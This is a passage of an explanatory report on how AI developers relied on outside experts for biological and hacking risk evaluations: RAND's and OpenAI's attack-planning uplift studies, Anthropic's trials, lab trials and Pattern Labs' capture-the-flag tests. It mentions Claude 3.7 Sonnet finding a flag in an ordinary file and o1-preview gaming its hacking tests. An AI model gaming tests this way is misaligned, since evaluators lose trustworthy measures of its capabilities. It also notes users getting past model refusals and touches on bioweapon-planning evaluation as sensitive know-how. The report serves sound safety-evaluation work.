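The first project covered weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Anthropic then hired Gryphon to identify other misuses of biology that its models should be trained not to help with. Casagrande said the firm held a series of workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. It asked them which scenarios they considered dangerous, what missing knowledge currently prevents each one, and whether a future model could supply that knowledge.

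The second of these questions mattered most. Many terrible things are possible in principle, but a model adds to the danger only when a lack of knowledge is holding attackers back. If an attacker mainly lacks money or equipment, training a model to refuse will achieve little.

The experts proposed a wide range of scenarios, including the collapse of an ecosystem, damage to the part of the economy that depends on biology, interference with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and the reconstruction of details redacted from sensitive scientific papers. The last is hard to guard against because a model could help by combining published facts that are harmless on their own.

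Casagrande wanted the results to stop developers from looking at AI safety through "a narrow lens". In December 2023 he described their use as still to come, and Anthropic has not explained how much they shaped its training. But the company's strongest safeguards, the filters it later introduced with Claude Opus 4, blocked what it called "a narrow class of potentially harmful information" related to weapons. A narrow filter obstructs fewer legitimate biologists, which is a good reason to prefer one, but it leaves the broader list to the model's ordinary training and user monitoring.

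Gryphon was meanwhile adapting its method for other companies to use. By October 2023, Rush listed governments and three leading developers among the firm's clients. Gryphon was writing sets of questions and answers to assess current models and predict the abilities of future ones. It was also drafting "Red Lines", levels of ability at which a model's risk of enabling misuse would probably outweigh its benefits to science and society.

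### What the two companies kept private

Amodei told senators that he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail", and offered private briefings to any who wanted more detail. When Semafor asked about the findings that autumn, Anthropic declined to add anything. Neither company has published the questions, the model's answers, the marking guide or the full list of misuse scenarios. Nor has either disclosed the price of the contracts or how many people worked on them.

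Much of this secrecy is easy to defend. A list of the points where weapons makers get stuck, with correct answers attached, would be dangerous to publish even if no AI model existed. The workshop results could be nearly as dangerous, since they matched harmful scenarios with the knowledge someone would need to carry them out.

Anthropic and Gryphon could still have published the share of questions that each version of the model answered correctly, without revealing what any question was about. Outsiders could then have seen how steep the trend was and judged whether it supported a forecast of two to three years. Anthropic showed that this was possible in September 2025, when it published graphs of how Claude's scores on a virology test had risen from one model to the next, and of how well people planned a hypothetical weapon with and without the model's help.

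## Did controlled studies show that models helped people plan biological attacks?

Two controlled studies published in January 2024 compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Neither showed that models helped people plan biological attacks, but both were too small to rule it out. RAND measured no benefit from two mid-2023 models, while OpenAI and Gryphon measured a small benefit from GPT-4 that could have been due to chance. In 2025, Anthropic measured much larger effects on written plans when it tested Claude Opus 4. Researchers have so far found only modest signs that models help people carry out procedures in real laboratories.

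### RAND's attack-planning exercise

In the summer of 2023, Mouton and colleagues at RAND divided 45 researchers into 15 teams of three. Each team played an attacker and wrote a plan for a biological attack. Twelve of the teams formed the main experiment. RAND wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and randomly assigned three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two had the internet plus one of two language models, which RAND called LLM A and LLM B. RAND withheld the models' real names so that readers would not draw conclusions about a particular product.

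The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. That allowed up to 3,600 hours across all 15 teams, or 24 times the expert time Anthropic reported for its first biosecurity project. RAND suggested that each main team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Some members knew little about past biological attacks, which suited RAND's aim of testing whether a model could supply that knowledge.

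Eighteen of the researchers came from Gryphon and 27 from RAND. Gryphon also helped design and run the exercise. RAND paid for it with gifts and its own income, and carried it out without classified information.

Eight judges scored the plans, four for biology and four for security. Two worked at RAND and two were affiliated with Gryphon. The others were a retired senior military officer, a member of a campus police department and two people in biotechnology investment. They used a nine-point scale, on which 1 meant a plan had catastrophic flaws and 9 meant it had none. After scoring the plans separately, they met for two days. For each plan, the judge who had given the lowest score explained why, then the judge who had given the highest did the same, and everyone submitted a final score.

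RAND calculated a "viability" score for each plan by multiplying its biology and operations scores and taking the square root. This penalises plans with uneven scores. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.0, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, although both average 3.

On average, the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than the teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

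| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B | Effect of having either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | −0.22 (p = 0.64) |
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | −0.75 (p = 0.37) |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | +0.31 (p = 0.41) |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher for viability than those with only the internet (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). The closest thing to a benefit was in operations, where the LLM A teams scored 0.88 points higher (p = 0.14). RAND pointed out that this was the only apparent benefit in four comparisons, which covered two models and two kinds of score.

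The chat logs and interviews help explain the scores. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. One of its teams said the model saved time but "doesn't seem to have anything that's not in the literature". LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers. One team said it had got the information it needed from LLM B, but it received the lowest viability score of the twelve. The exercise therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, and RAND did not test any model without them.

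RAND also added three teams with access to a model to one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 teams. The other team was very experienced with language models, including getting past their refusals, but lacked experience in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of all.

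That score is somewhat inflated, because only four judges marked the plan and they did not hold the usual meeting, after which the other teams' scores fell by more than half a point on average. RAND concluded from the chat logs that the team succeeded mostly because it read scientific papers carefully, not because of the model. Who was on a team apparently mattered much more than whether the team had a model.

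### How large an effect could RAND have missed?

RAND's scores did not fully support its conclusion that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models of summer 2023. Finding no effect is informative only if the experiment would probably have detected one that existed, and RAND published enough figures to calculate that probability.

The calculation starts with the standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two groups would typically vary by chance if RAND repeated the exercise with new teams. RAND reported a t-value of −0.49, which is the gap divided by its standard error. Dividing the gap of 0.22 by 0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45, and calculating it directly from the twelve teams' scores gives 0.46.

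With so few teams, a gap must be about 2.2 standard errors to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That is 2.2 × 0.46, or about 1.0 point, which matches RAND's statement that it could have detected a change of approximately 1.0. But if a model's true effect were exactly 1.0 point, the measured gap would fall short of the cut-off about half the time. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which requires the true effect to be roughly 0.9 standard errors larger. The smallest effect RAND could reliably detect was therefore about 3.1 × 0.46, or 1.4 points.

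| True improvement from a model | Approximate chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 17% |
| 1.0 points | 50% |
| 1.4 points | 80% |
| 2.0 points | 97% |

An improvement of 1.4 points would have been large, raising the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 4.9. In RAND's definitions, that is from about halfway between "significant flaws" and "multiple flaws" to nearly "several modest flaws". The study would have missed a half-point improvement five times out of six. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decline of 1.2 points to an improvement of 0.8, so the scores rule out a very large benefit but provide little evidence about a moderate one.

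The result also depended heavily on individual teams, because only four worked without a model. One of these spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and received the lowest score of the four. Without that scenario, the gap between the teams with a model and those without would have been 0.57 points instead of 0.22.

RAND acknowledged that its sample was small and estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. That estimate is low, because an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require more than thirty times as many, or about 400 teams.

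The chat logs are better evidence for RAND's conclusion than the scores. RAND's researchers read the logs and found no answer that gave a team a meaningful advantage over using the internet alone. This is an expert judgement, like Gryphon's for Anthropic, and it does not depend on the number of teams. But it applies only to what two models with safeguards told these particular users. RAND summarized its work most accurately near the end of its report, where it wrote that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

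### Why Casagrande described a different result

In December 2023, the month before RAND published, Casagrande described the same experiment to senators. He said that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better", while the scientific side was "not significantly different". The published tables support his account of the scientific side. Operational scores were also higher for the teams with a model, but neither the gap for both models (0.31 points) nor the gap for LLM A (0.88 points) was statistically significant.

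Casagrande might have meant "significantly" in the everyday sense of "a lot". That reading doesn't fit the combined results, because the gap in biology, where he reported no significant difference, was more than twice the gap in operations. It fits the results for LLM A better. Teams with that model beat the internet-only teams on operations in three scenarios and tied in the fourth, and their average deficit in biology was smaller than their advantage in operations. Casagrande also wrote of teams having "a frontier LLM", in the singular, which is consistent with his describing the results for one model.

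LLM A's result comes closer to statistical significance if teams are compared only with others in the same scenario, which removes the differences in difficulty between scenarios. The p-value then falls from 0.14 to about 0.10, or to just above 0.05 in a one-sided test for improvement. Someone who had seen that last figure might have called the effect significant, although it would have been the best of four comparisons. Including the three extra teams shrinks the overall operational advantage from 0.31 to 0.23 points.

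Casagrande may also have seen earlier scores. The judges lowered their marks considerably after their meeting, and RAND's tables contain only the final ones, so they can't settle the question. He warned senators that the finding was preliminary because there were few teams. Even so, he told them about a benefit that RAND did not report, and he headed the firm that had supplied 18 of the testers and two of the judges.

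### OpenAI's study with 100 people

OpenAI and Gryphon tested individuals instead of teams, which let them afford a larger sample. The participants were 50 biologists and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it.

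Gryphon supplied much of the specialist work the study needed, including the tasks, the rubrics and the first round of grading. It also trained the participants, and its ethics board oversaw their consent. Casagrande was one of the study's 13 authors.

The graders did not know which participants had used GPT-4. They scored accuracy out of 10, based on whether participants included the necessary steps. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in that part of the task, because a real attempt would already have failed. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Completeness, which covered the practical details needed to carry out each step, rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points. The model did not make people faster, and their plans were no more original.

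None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Without such a correction, a researcher who runs 50 tests at the 5% level should expect two or three significant results by chance, even if no real differences exist. OpenAI used the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The study had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people. If OpenAI counted all 50 combinations, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 to be significant, and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect rose by roughly 60%.

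In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference, presumably the one for experts, would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without the correction. If OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its main measure before the study began, it could fairly have reported a positive result. Choosing it after seeing the data would invite the false alarms that the correction is meant to prevent. But missing a real danger is a worse mistake in a safety test than raising a false alarm, as OpenAI acknowledged. A developer that misses a danger may release a harmful model, while one that raises a false alarm mostly loses time and money.

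For this reason, OpenAI's headline finding of "at most a mild uplift" was too reassuring. The average improvement among experts was mild, but the study could detect only very large effects, so the true improvement may have been much larger, or zero. OpenAI was more careful in its discussion, where it wrote that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats".

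The experts' larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more than students, because only the experts had the research-only GPT-4. The completeness scores may also overstate how much GPT-4 added to participants' knowledge, because language models write long answers and people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find.

OpenAI's and RAND's results are compatible, although they appear to disagree. OpenAI thought its research-only model, larger sample and different tasks might explain the difference, but chance might also explain it. The studies used different scoring scales, but if a model had improved the plans in RAND's exercise by 0.88 points, RAND would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting the improvement. The studies also were not fully independent, because both depended on Gryphon's idea of what a good plan looks like.

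OpenAI kept its study small partly because each participant learns something about biological threats. It also found such studies expensive, which helps explain why developers continued to rely on question-and-answer tests, as OpenAI did for its o1 models later that year.

### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ran several controlled trials, each with a control group that had only the internet. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI's study with Gryphon apparently did not qualify, perhaps because it involved an older model.

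To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic hired the participants through two recruiting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

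The control group scored an average of 25%, compared with 42% for people using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, and 63% for people using Opus 4. Anthropic gave a margin of ±13 percentage points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. Even if these margins are standard errors, the least favourable interpretation, the gap between the two groups is about twice its own standard error. Although the groups were small, this is far stronger evidence of help with planning than RAND or OpenAI had found. But every participant made at least one critical mistake, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

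Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing the average score with the model by the average score without it. The ratio was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Before the trial, Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but too close to the limit for Anthropic to rule out danger.

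The caution was reasonable because a ratio is very sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the limit. The upper threshold was impossible to reach, because with a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, it was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

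Outsiders strongly influenced the number that Anthropic compared with its limit. The recruiting firms supplied the people whose unaided work set the baseline, and Deloitte scored that work. Deloitte also revised its rubric between trials. Anthropic used the new rubric when it reported an uplift of 1.53 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, so that the models could be compared.

Anthropic described trials based on written plans as "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, which also depend on tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. The company had still used a similar threshold, to be conservative.

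### Larger effects on paper in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of whether Claude Mythos Preview could help biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours of working time to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. The grading rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

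The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six people with only the internet. The best protocol still had two critical failures, and the group's average was well above the 1.8 that Anthropic would have considered notable.

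These groups were too small to reliably show small differences. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those who used its successor, although they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures on its own, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it.

Zhang and colleagues had found something similar two months earlier. In their study, access to models made novices four times as accurate (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9), and novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four question sets that both groups attempted. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so a trial with inexperienced users may underestimate how much a model could help someone who knows how to use it. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information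 despite the models' safeguards.

However, the participants were not much like attackers. Most of the written questions went to just ten people without scientific training, who alternated between working with and without models. The questions came from existing tests of biological knowledge and did not ask anyone to plan an attack.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic event. This trial had no internet-only comparison group, so the graders had to judge how much the model had helped. They found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, and they thought the overall results were similar to those for earlier models.

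### From the page to the laboratory

The planning studies could not show whether a better plan leads to a better result. Testing that requires laboratory work, which researchers have done with harmless materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to get common bacteria to produce a protein, some with the help of a model and others with only the internet. OpenAI supplied the models, while Los Alamos designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research fund. Los Alamos concluded that AI could help novices carry out complex experiments, but a pilot cannot establish by how much.

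The eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger. Active Site, a non-profit, ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. About half had only the internet, and the rest could also use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes completing all the core tasks as the most demanding measure. Only nine people did so, four with models and five without.

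As in RAND's exercise, the trial was less sensitive than its designers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

But Hong and colleagues could learn more from their data than RAND could, because they also recorded success on each task and progress through its steps. Combining the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes the possibility of no effect but makes a very large effect unlikely. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and on average they succeeded about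 six days sooner.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Those who had models thought less of them at the end than in the second week, while those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Specialists had expected the models to make a bigger difference. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Hong and colleagues reported that the forecasters expected 27% of the people with models to complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, that several people had lowered their estimates of the current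 risk somewhat after seeing the results. The overestimate is a reason for caution about expert opinion, on which developers had relied almost entirely in 2023.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Its funders included the developers' Frontier Model Forum, which had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. Four new leading models came out while the participants were at work. Righetti therefore proposed running such trials about twice a year, instead of before each release, and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. The existing laboratory trials involved novices, who may not be the people a model would help most, but he warned that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to organise.

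Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of tacit knowledge, such as how to handle cells, only partly explained the novices' poor results. Their team from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including about which materials and methods to use. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. Better advice would not teach novices manual skills, but it would remove one of the obstacles that held the participants back in 2025.

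## Who supplied the tests of hacking ability?

Developers relied on contracted experts for biology tests from the start, but relied on them less for hacking tests. In 2023 and 2024 they took many of their hacking tasks from public competitions and had their own security staff choose and run them. Outside firms became more visible once models began to solve the public tasks. By February 2025 Anthropic was crediting a small Israeli company, Pattern Labs, for its main hacking tests, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI soon credited it too.

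### How capture-the-flag works

The usual test of a model's hacking ability is a capture-the-flag challenge. The organiser builds a computer system with a deliberate flaw and hides a secret string of text, called the flag, where only a successful attacker should be able to read it. A mock library website, for example, might keep the flag in the librarian's account. People also use these challenges to teach security, and there are new competitions every year. *Cybench* (2024), a test of 40 challenges from four competitions, describes them as ranging from toy puzzles to accurate simulations of professional hacking.

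A computer can score the result because the flag is either right or wrong. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues gave a Google DeepMind model up to 30 commands per challenge. They counted a success if the flag appeared in a command, in the command's output or in the model's text. Checking for the flag takes no knowledge of hacking. Biological plans contain no such string, so RAND needed a panel of judges to score them.

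Automatic scoring also makes tests easy to repeat, and as with Gryphon's questions, the number of attempts affects the result. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the Cybench challenges within five attempts. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* counts every challenge the model solved at least once and reports 15 out of 34, or 44%. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task and Anthropic often allowed 30, so their percentages are not comparable.

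A model can find the flag without hacking anything. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble connecting to the program it was supposed to attack, so it searched the machine it was working on and found the flag in an ordinary file. Anthropic read some of the transcripts to catch such cases. OpenAI (2024) mentioned in its system card for o1 that an earlier model, o1-preview, had also gamed its hacking tests. Scores can also be too low, because a model that completes nine steps out of ten gets the same mark as one that completes none.

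### Where each developer got its tasks

| Developer and model | Tasks | Result | Stated source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.0 (2023–24) | InterCode-CTF, among others | 29% of InterCode-CTF | Public set of high-school challenges |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | Six classes of task | 30% on one task, with hints | None named |
| Meta, Llama 3 405B (July 2024) | Two one-hour challenges for 62 people | No significant uplift | Hack The Box, a hacking-practice service |
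| OpenAI, o1 (December 2024) | More than 100 | 46% of high-school, 13% of college and 13% of professional tasks | Hacking competitions |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 36, plus 34 from Cybench | 17 of the 36 and 15 of the 34 | Pattern Labs, academics and competitions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.0 Flash (March 2025) | 50 | 11 | Pattern Labs |

These scores are now out of date. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could finish before April 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It could also carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks by itself when testers directed it to. Anthropic has since released newer models.

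In *Gemini* (2023), Google reported that its first Gemini models could solve entry-level challenges but struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. Google DeepMind gave more detail in a 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities. Its largest model only marginally beat an open-source competitor on InterCode-CTF, according to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024). *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the company also wrote a harder set of challenges in-house and used Hack The Box for the hardest level. Outside groups, which Google did not name, examined Gemini's hacking ability separately in 2023, using their own methods and writing their own reports.

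The 29% score shows that testers need more than a good set of tasks. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports 95% on InterCode-CTF with straightforward prompting and a simple agent, a program that lets a model issue commands and see the results. Newer models probably account for part of the improvement. But testers also need to know how to get the best out of a model, and that skill was mostly found inside the AI companies.

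OpenAI took its tasks from hacking competitions at three levels. Its in-house cybersecurity expert checked that each college and professional task required real exploitation and couldn't be solved in one step or by copying a textbook example. The o1 model scored lower than o1-preview, which had solved 25% of the college tasks and 16% of the professional ones. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction following, and rated both models' cyber risk as low. Outside testers also probed o1's hacking ability, but the published scores come from the competition tasks.

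Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* is less clear about who supplied the tests. Anthropic asked the model to find advanced flaws in software and write code to exploit them. A high score would have counted as a sign of danger only if security researchers also read the transcripts and judged that the model showed an expert's intuition. They were not concerned by the 30% score on one task, because the model had needed substantial hints and the test assumed that an attacker had already reached the last difficult step. Anthropic called these people "our expert security researchers" and "our expert advisors", which could mean employees or contractors.

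Meta relied most clearly on its own staff, and its test is the only one in the table that measured uplift. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices with other technical backgrounds. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice system without a model, then an hour attacking a different one with Llama 3 405B. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice completed the attack on either system.

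Everyone in Meta's study worked without the model first, so practice could explain the novices' improvement. RAND and OpenAI had avoided this problem in their biology studies by using separate groups. Some volunteers may also have rushed the second hour to get to meetings, which could have biased the results in the other direction. Like RAND's study, Meta's could detect only large effects.

Meta's engineers also built automatic tests, which they published for others to use. One tested whether Llama 3 could carry out the phases of a ransomware attack on a practice machine. The model was good at finding open services but did not exploit a flaw in any of 85 runs.

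### Pattern Labs, later Irregular

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Pattern Labs in 2023. They had met through competitive debating at Tel Aviv University, and both had served in Israeli military intelligence, Lahav in Unit 81 and Nevo for 12 years in Unit 8200, according to a CTech profile (2026). Lahav had also been an AI researcher at IBM, and Nevo had led work on wildfire detection at Google, as CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reported.

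The founders told CTech that they approached people in AI, asked which security problems they couldn't solve, and offered to work on them for free. This led to work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Unpaid work leaves little public trace, so the firm was probably involved before its clients began to credit it:

- **February 2025:** Anthropic cites Pattern Labs in the Claude 3.7 card as the "expert partners" behind its hacking tests. Irregular later confirmed that the phrase referred to the firm.
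- **March 2025:** Google DeepMind thanks Lahav, Nevo and two colleagues for access to their testing platform and library of tasks.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI cites the firm's evaluations in its card for o3 and o4-mini, and does so again for GPT-5 in August.
- **September 2025:** The firm, now called Irregular, names the UK government as a partner in *Introducing Frontier AI Security*.

Much of the work behind the first two credits probably took place in 2024, because building and checking dozens of original challenges takes a long time.

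The Claude 3.7 card shows most clearly what outsiders supplied. Expert partners wrote all 13 tasks on breaking into remote servers, so Anthropic could be sure that the solutions were not in the model's training data. Claude solved five of them. Outside experts also picked four tasks from recent competitions. These tasks involved working out what a program does without its source code, and Claude solved none of them. Anthropic described its cryptography and network tasks as custom-made but did not say who made them.

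The most realistic tests were three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, which Anthropic developed with academics at Carnegie Mellon University. Claude extracted all the target data from two of the three. It used Incalmo, a set of attack tools built by one of Anthropic's researchers and the academics, to handle the low-level details. Claude solved none of a separate set of four network challenges in which it had to chain the steps together by itself.

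Pattern Labs also supplied SOLVE, a system that rates the difficulty of a challenge from 0 to 10 according to how hard it is to analyse the code, find the flaw and exploit it, and how much specialist knowledge that takes. Anthropic used these ratings to decide which tests to run. It held back tasks rated 7 or higher until a model had solved medium ones in several categories, or until security experts judged that the model would greatly help unsophisticated attackers. Claude 3.7 met neither condition, so Anthropic did not run the hardest tasks.

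Google DeepMind needed less help with the threat model. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's own threat-intelligence group had catalogued. They used Google's records of past break-ins and a survey of experts to work out which stages of an attack take the most effort. Then they chose 50 tasks from Pattern Labs' unpublished library to match those stages.

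The results from Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues suggest why a developer might want such tasks. The model succeeded 40% of the time on tasks about avoiding detection, but only about 6% of the time on exploiting flaws. Most existing tests focused on exploitation, so they could have missed the skills the model was better at. The researchers still judged that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough ability.

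In September 2025 Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million from investors and was earning millions a year. It had 25 employees at the time and 40 by the following year. The founders told CTech that several seven-figure contracts had made the company profitable in 2025 "almost by accident". The fees OpenAI paid all its GPT-4 testers probably totalled no more than a fifth of the value of one such contract, though the contract may cover more than testing. Irregular also develops defences for AI systems, and its founders hope to build a security company as large as Palo Alto Networks.

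### Was hacking more in-house than biology?

Technology companies already employed people who knew about hacking. Google had investigators whose job was to study real attacks, and no AI developer had a comparable department for biological weapons. Meta found 31 offensive-security experts among its own staff who were willing to volunteer, whereas RAND had borrowed many of its biology testers from Gryphon.

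Hacking tasks were also free and safe to share. A competition can publish its challenges because the flaws are in systems built for the competition, while Gryphon had to keep its questions secret. Mistakes were also easier to find and fix. An engineer who sets up a challenge badly can correct it and run it again the same afternoon, but an error in a biology answer key may go unnoticed if nobody on the staff knows the subject.

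Several developers tested for hacking and biological risks differently in the same round of testing. For Gemini, Google had domain experts grade the model's answers to 50 questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the hacking challenges needed no such graders. Meta ran its hacking study with employees. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a separate study of chemical and biological attack plans, in which subject experts checked the plans. Amazon followed a similar pattern in 2025, when it tested its Nova Premier model on 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, alongside studies with human experts, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). It worked with Deloitte on biology and with a research group at Carnegie Mellon on chemistry, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025).

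Competition organisers wrote the public challenges that OpenAI used, and OpenAI's expert selected from them. Developers seem to have got much of their hacking knowledge for free from outsiders, rather than already having it in-house.

The free tests soon became too easy. In under a year, Claude went from solving less than a quarter of InterCode-CTF to nearly all of it. By mid-2025 Google DeepMind's in-house challenges had also become too easy, while those from Hack The Box were still too hard, so none of its three sets showed much difference between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. OpenAI stopped reporting results on high-school-level challenges because they had become too easy, as it explained in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), though its in-house expert was still sorting tasks by level.

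Public challenges can also end up in a model's training data, where it may learn the answers. This was one reason Anthropic had new ones made. OpenAI deliberately trained a version of gpt-oss to be as good at hacking as possible, using data that included the college-level challenges, so OpenAI could no longer use them to test that version.

A more basic problem was that public challenges are unlike real attacks. Most test a single skill, while a real intruder has to find a way in, move between machines and avoid being noticed. Anthropic did not consider its Cybench results "load-bearing" for its threat model, and regarded attacks on whole networks as the key indicator of catastrophic risk. When the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, the US institute used Cybench, while the UK institute compared public tasks with privately developed ones (NIST,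 2024).

People who can write realistic attacks have often learned how in government service. Nevo told CTech that in meetings with leading AI figures, he and Lahav were often the only ones who understood "cybersecurity at the level of advanced attacks". He was promoting his company, Pattern Labs, but its client list suggests that developers found the expertise useful. Google DeepMind turned to the company even though it had access to Google's own security staff. Some people acquired the skill outside government, including university researchers who helped build Anthropic's most realistic networks.

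Hacking tests relied less on contracted experts than biology tests did in 2023 and 2024, with some exceptions, such as the outside security specialists OpenAI hired for GPT-4. By early 2025 the difference had narrowed, at least at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers had started their biology testing with outsiders and tried to turn their knowledge into repeatable tests. For hacking, they already had tests that anyone could repeat, and they went to outsiders when those became too easy.

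The last difference between the biology and hacking tests is how they are graded. Outside biologists often had to return to grade new answers, but a developer can run a hacking challenge on one model after another without the person who wrote it. The developer needs that person again when the challenge becomes too easy for new models, which happened to InterCode-CTF in less than a year.

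## How much of the developers' catastrophic-risk rules came from outsiders?

Developers wrote most of their own catastrophic-risk rules, but they needed outsiders' knowledge of biology to apply them. The first versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published between September 2023 and May 2024, did not name any biosecurity firms. But when OpenAI tested its o1 model under its rules in late 2024, nine of its ten biological and chemical tests used questions or scenarios that came at least partly from outside the company.

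### How the rules defined biological danger

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not lower its level, because someone who stole the model could undo that training cheaply. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to level 3 before the required security was ready.

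OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four levels of risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- **Low:** the model is about as useful as textbooks and search engines.
- **Medium:** it meaningfully helps existing experts create a known threat.
- **High:** it helps someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, create a known threat, or it enables an expert to develop a new one.
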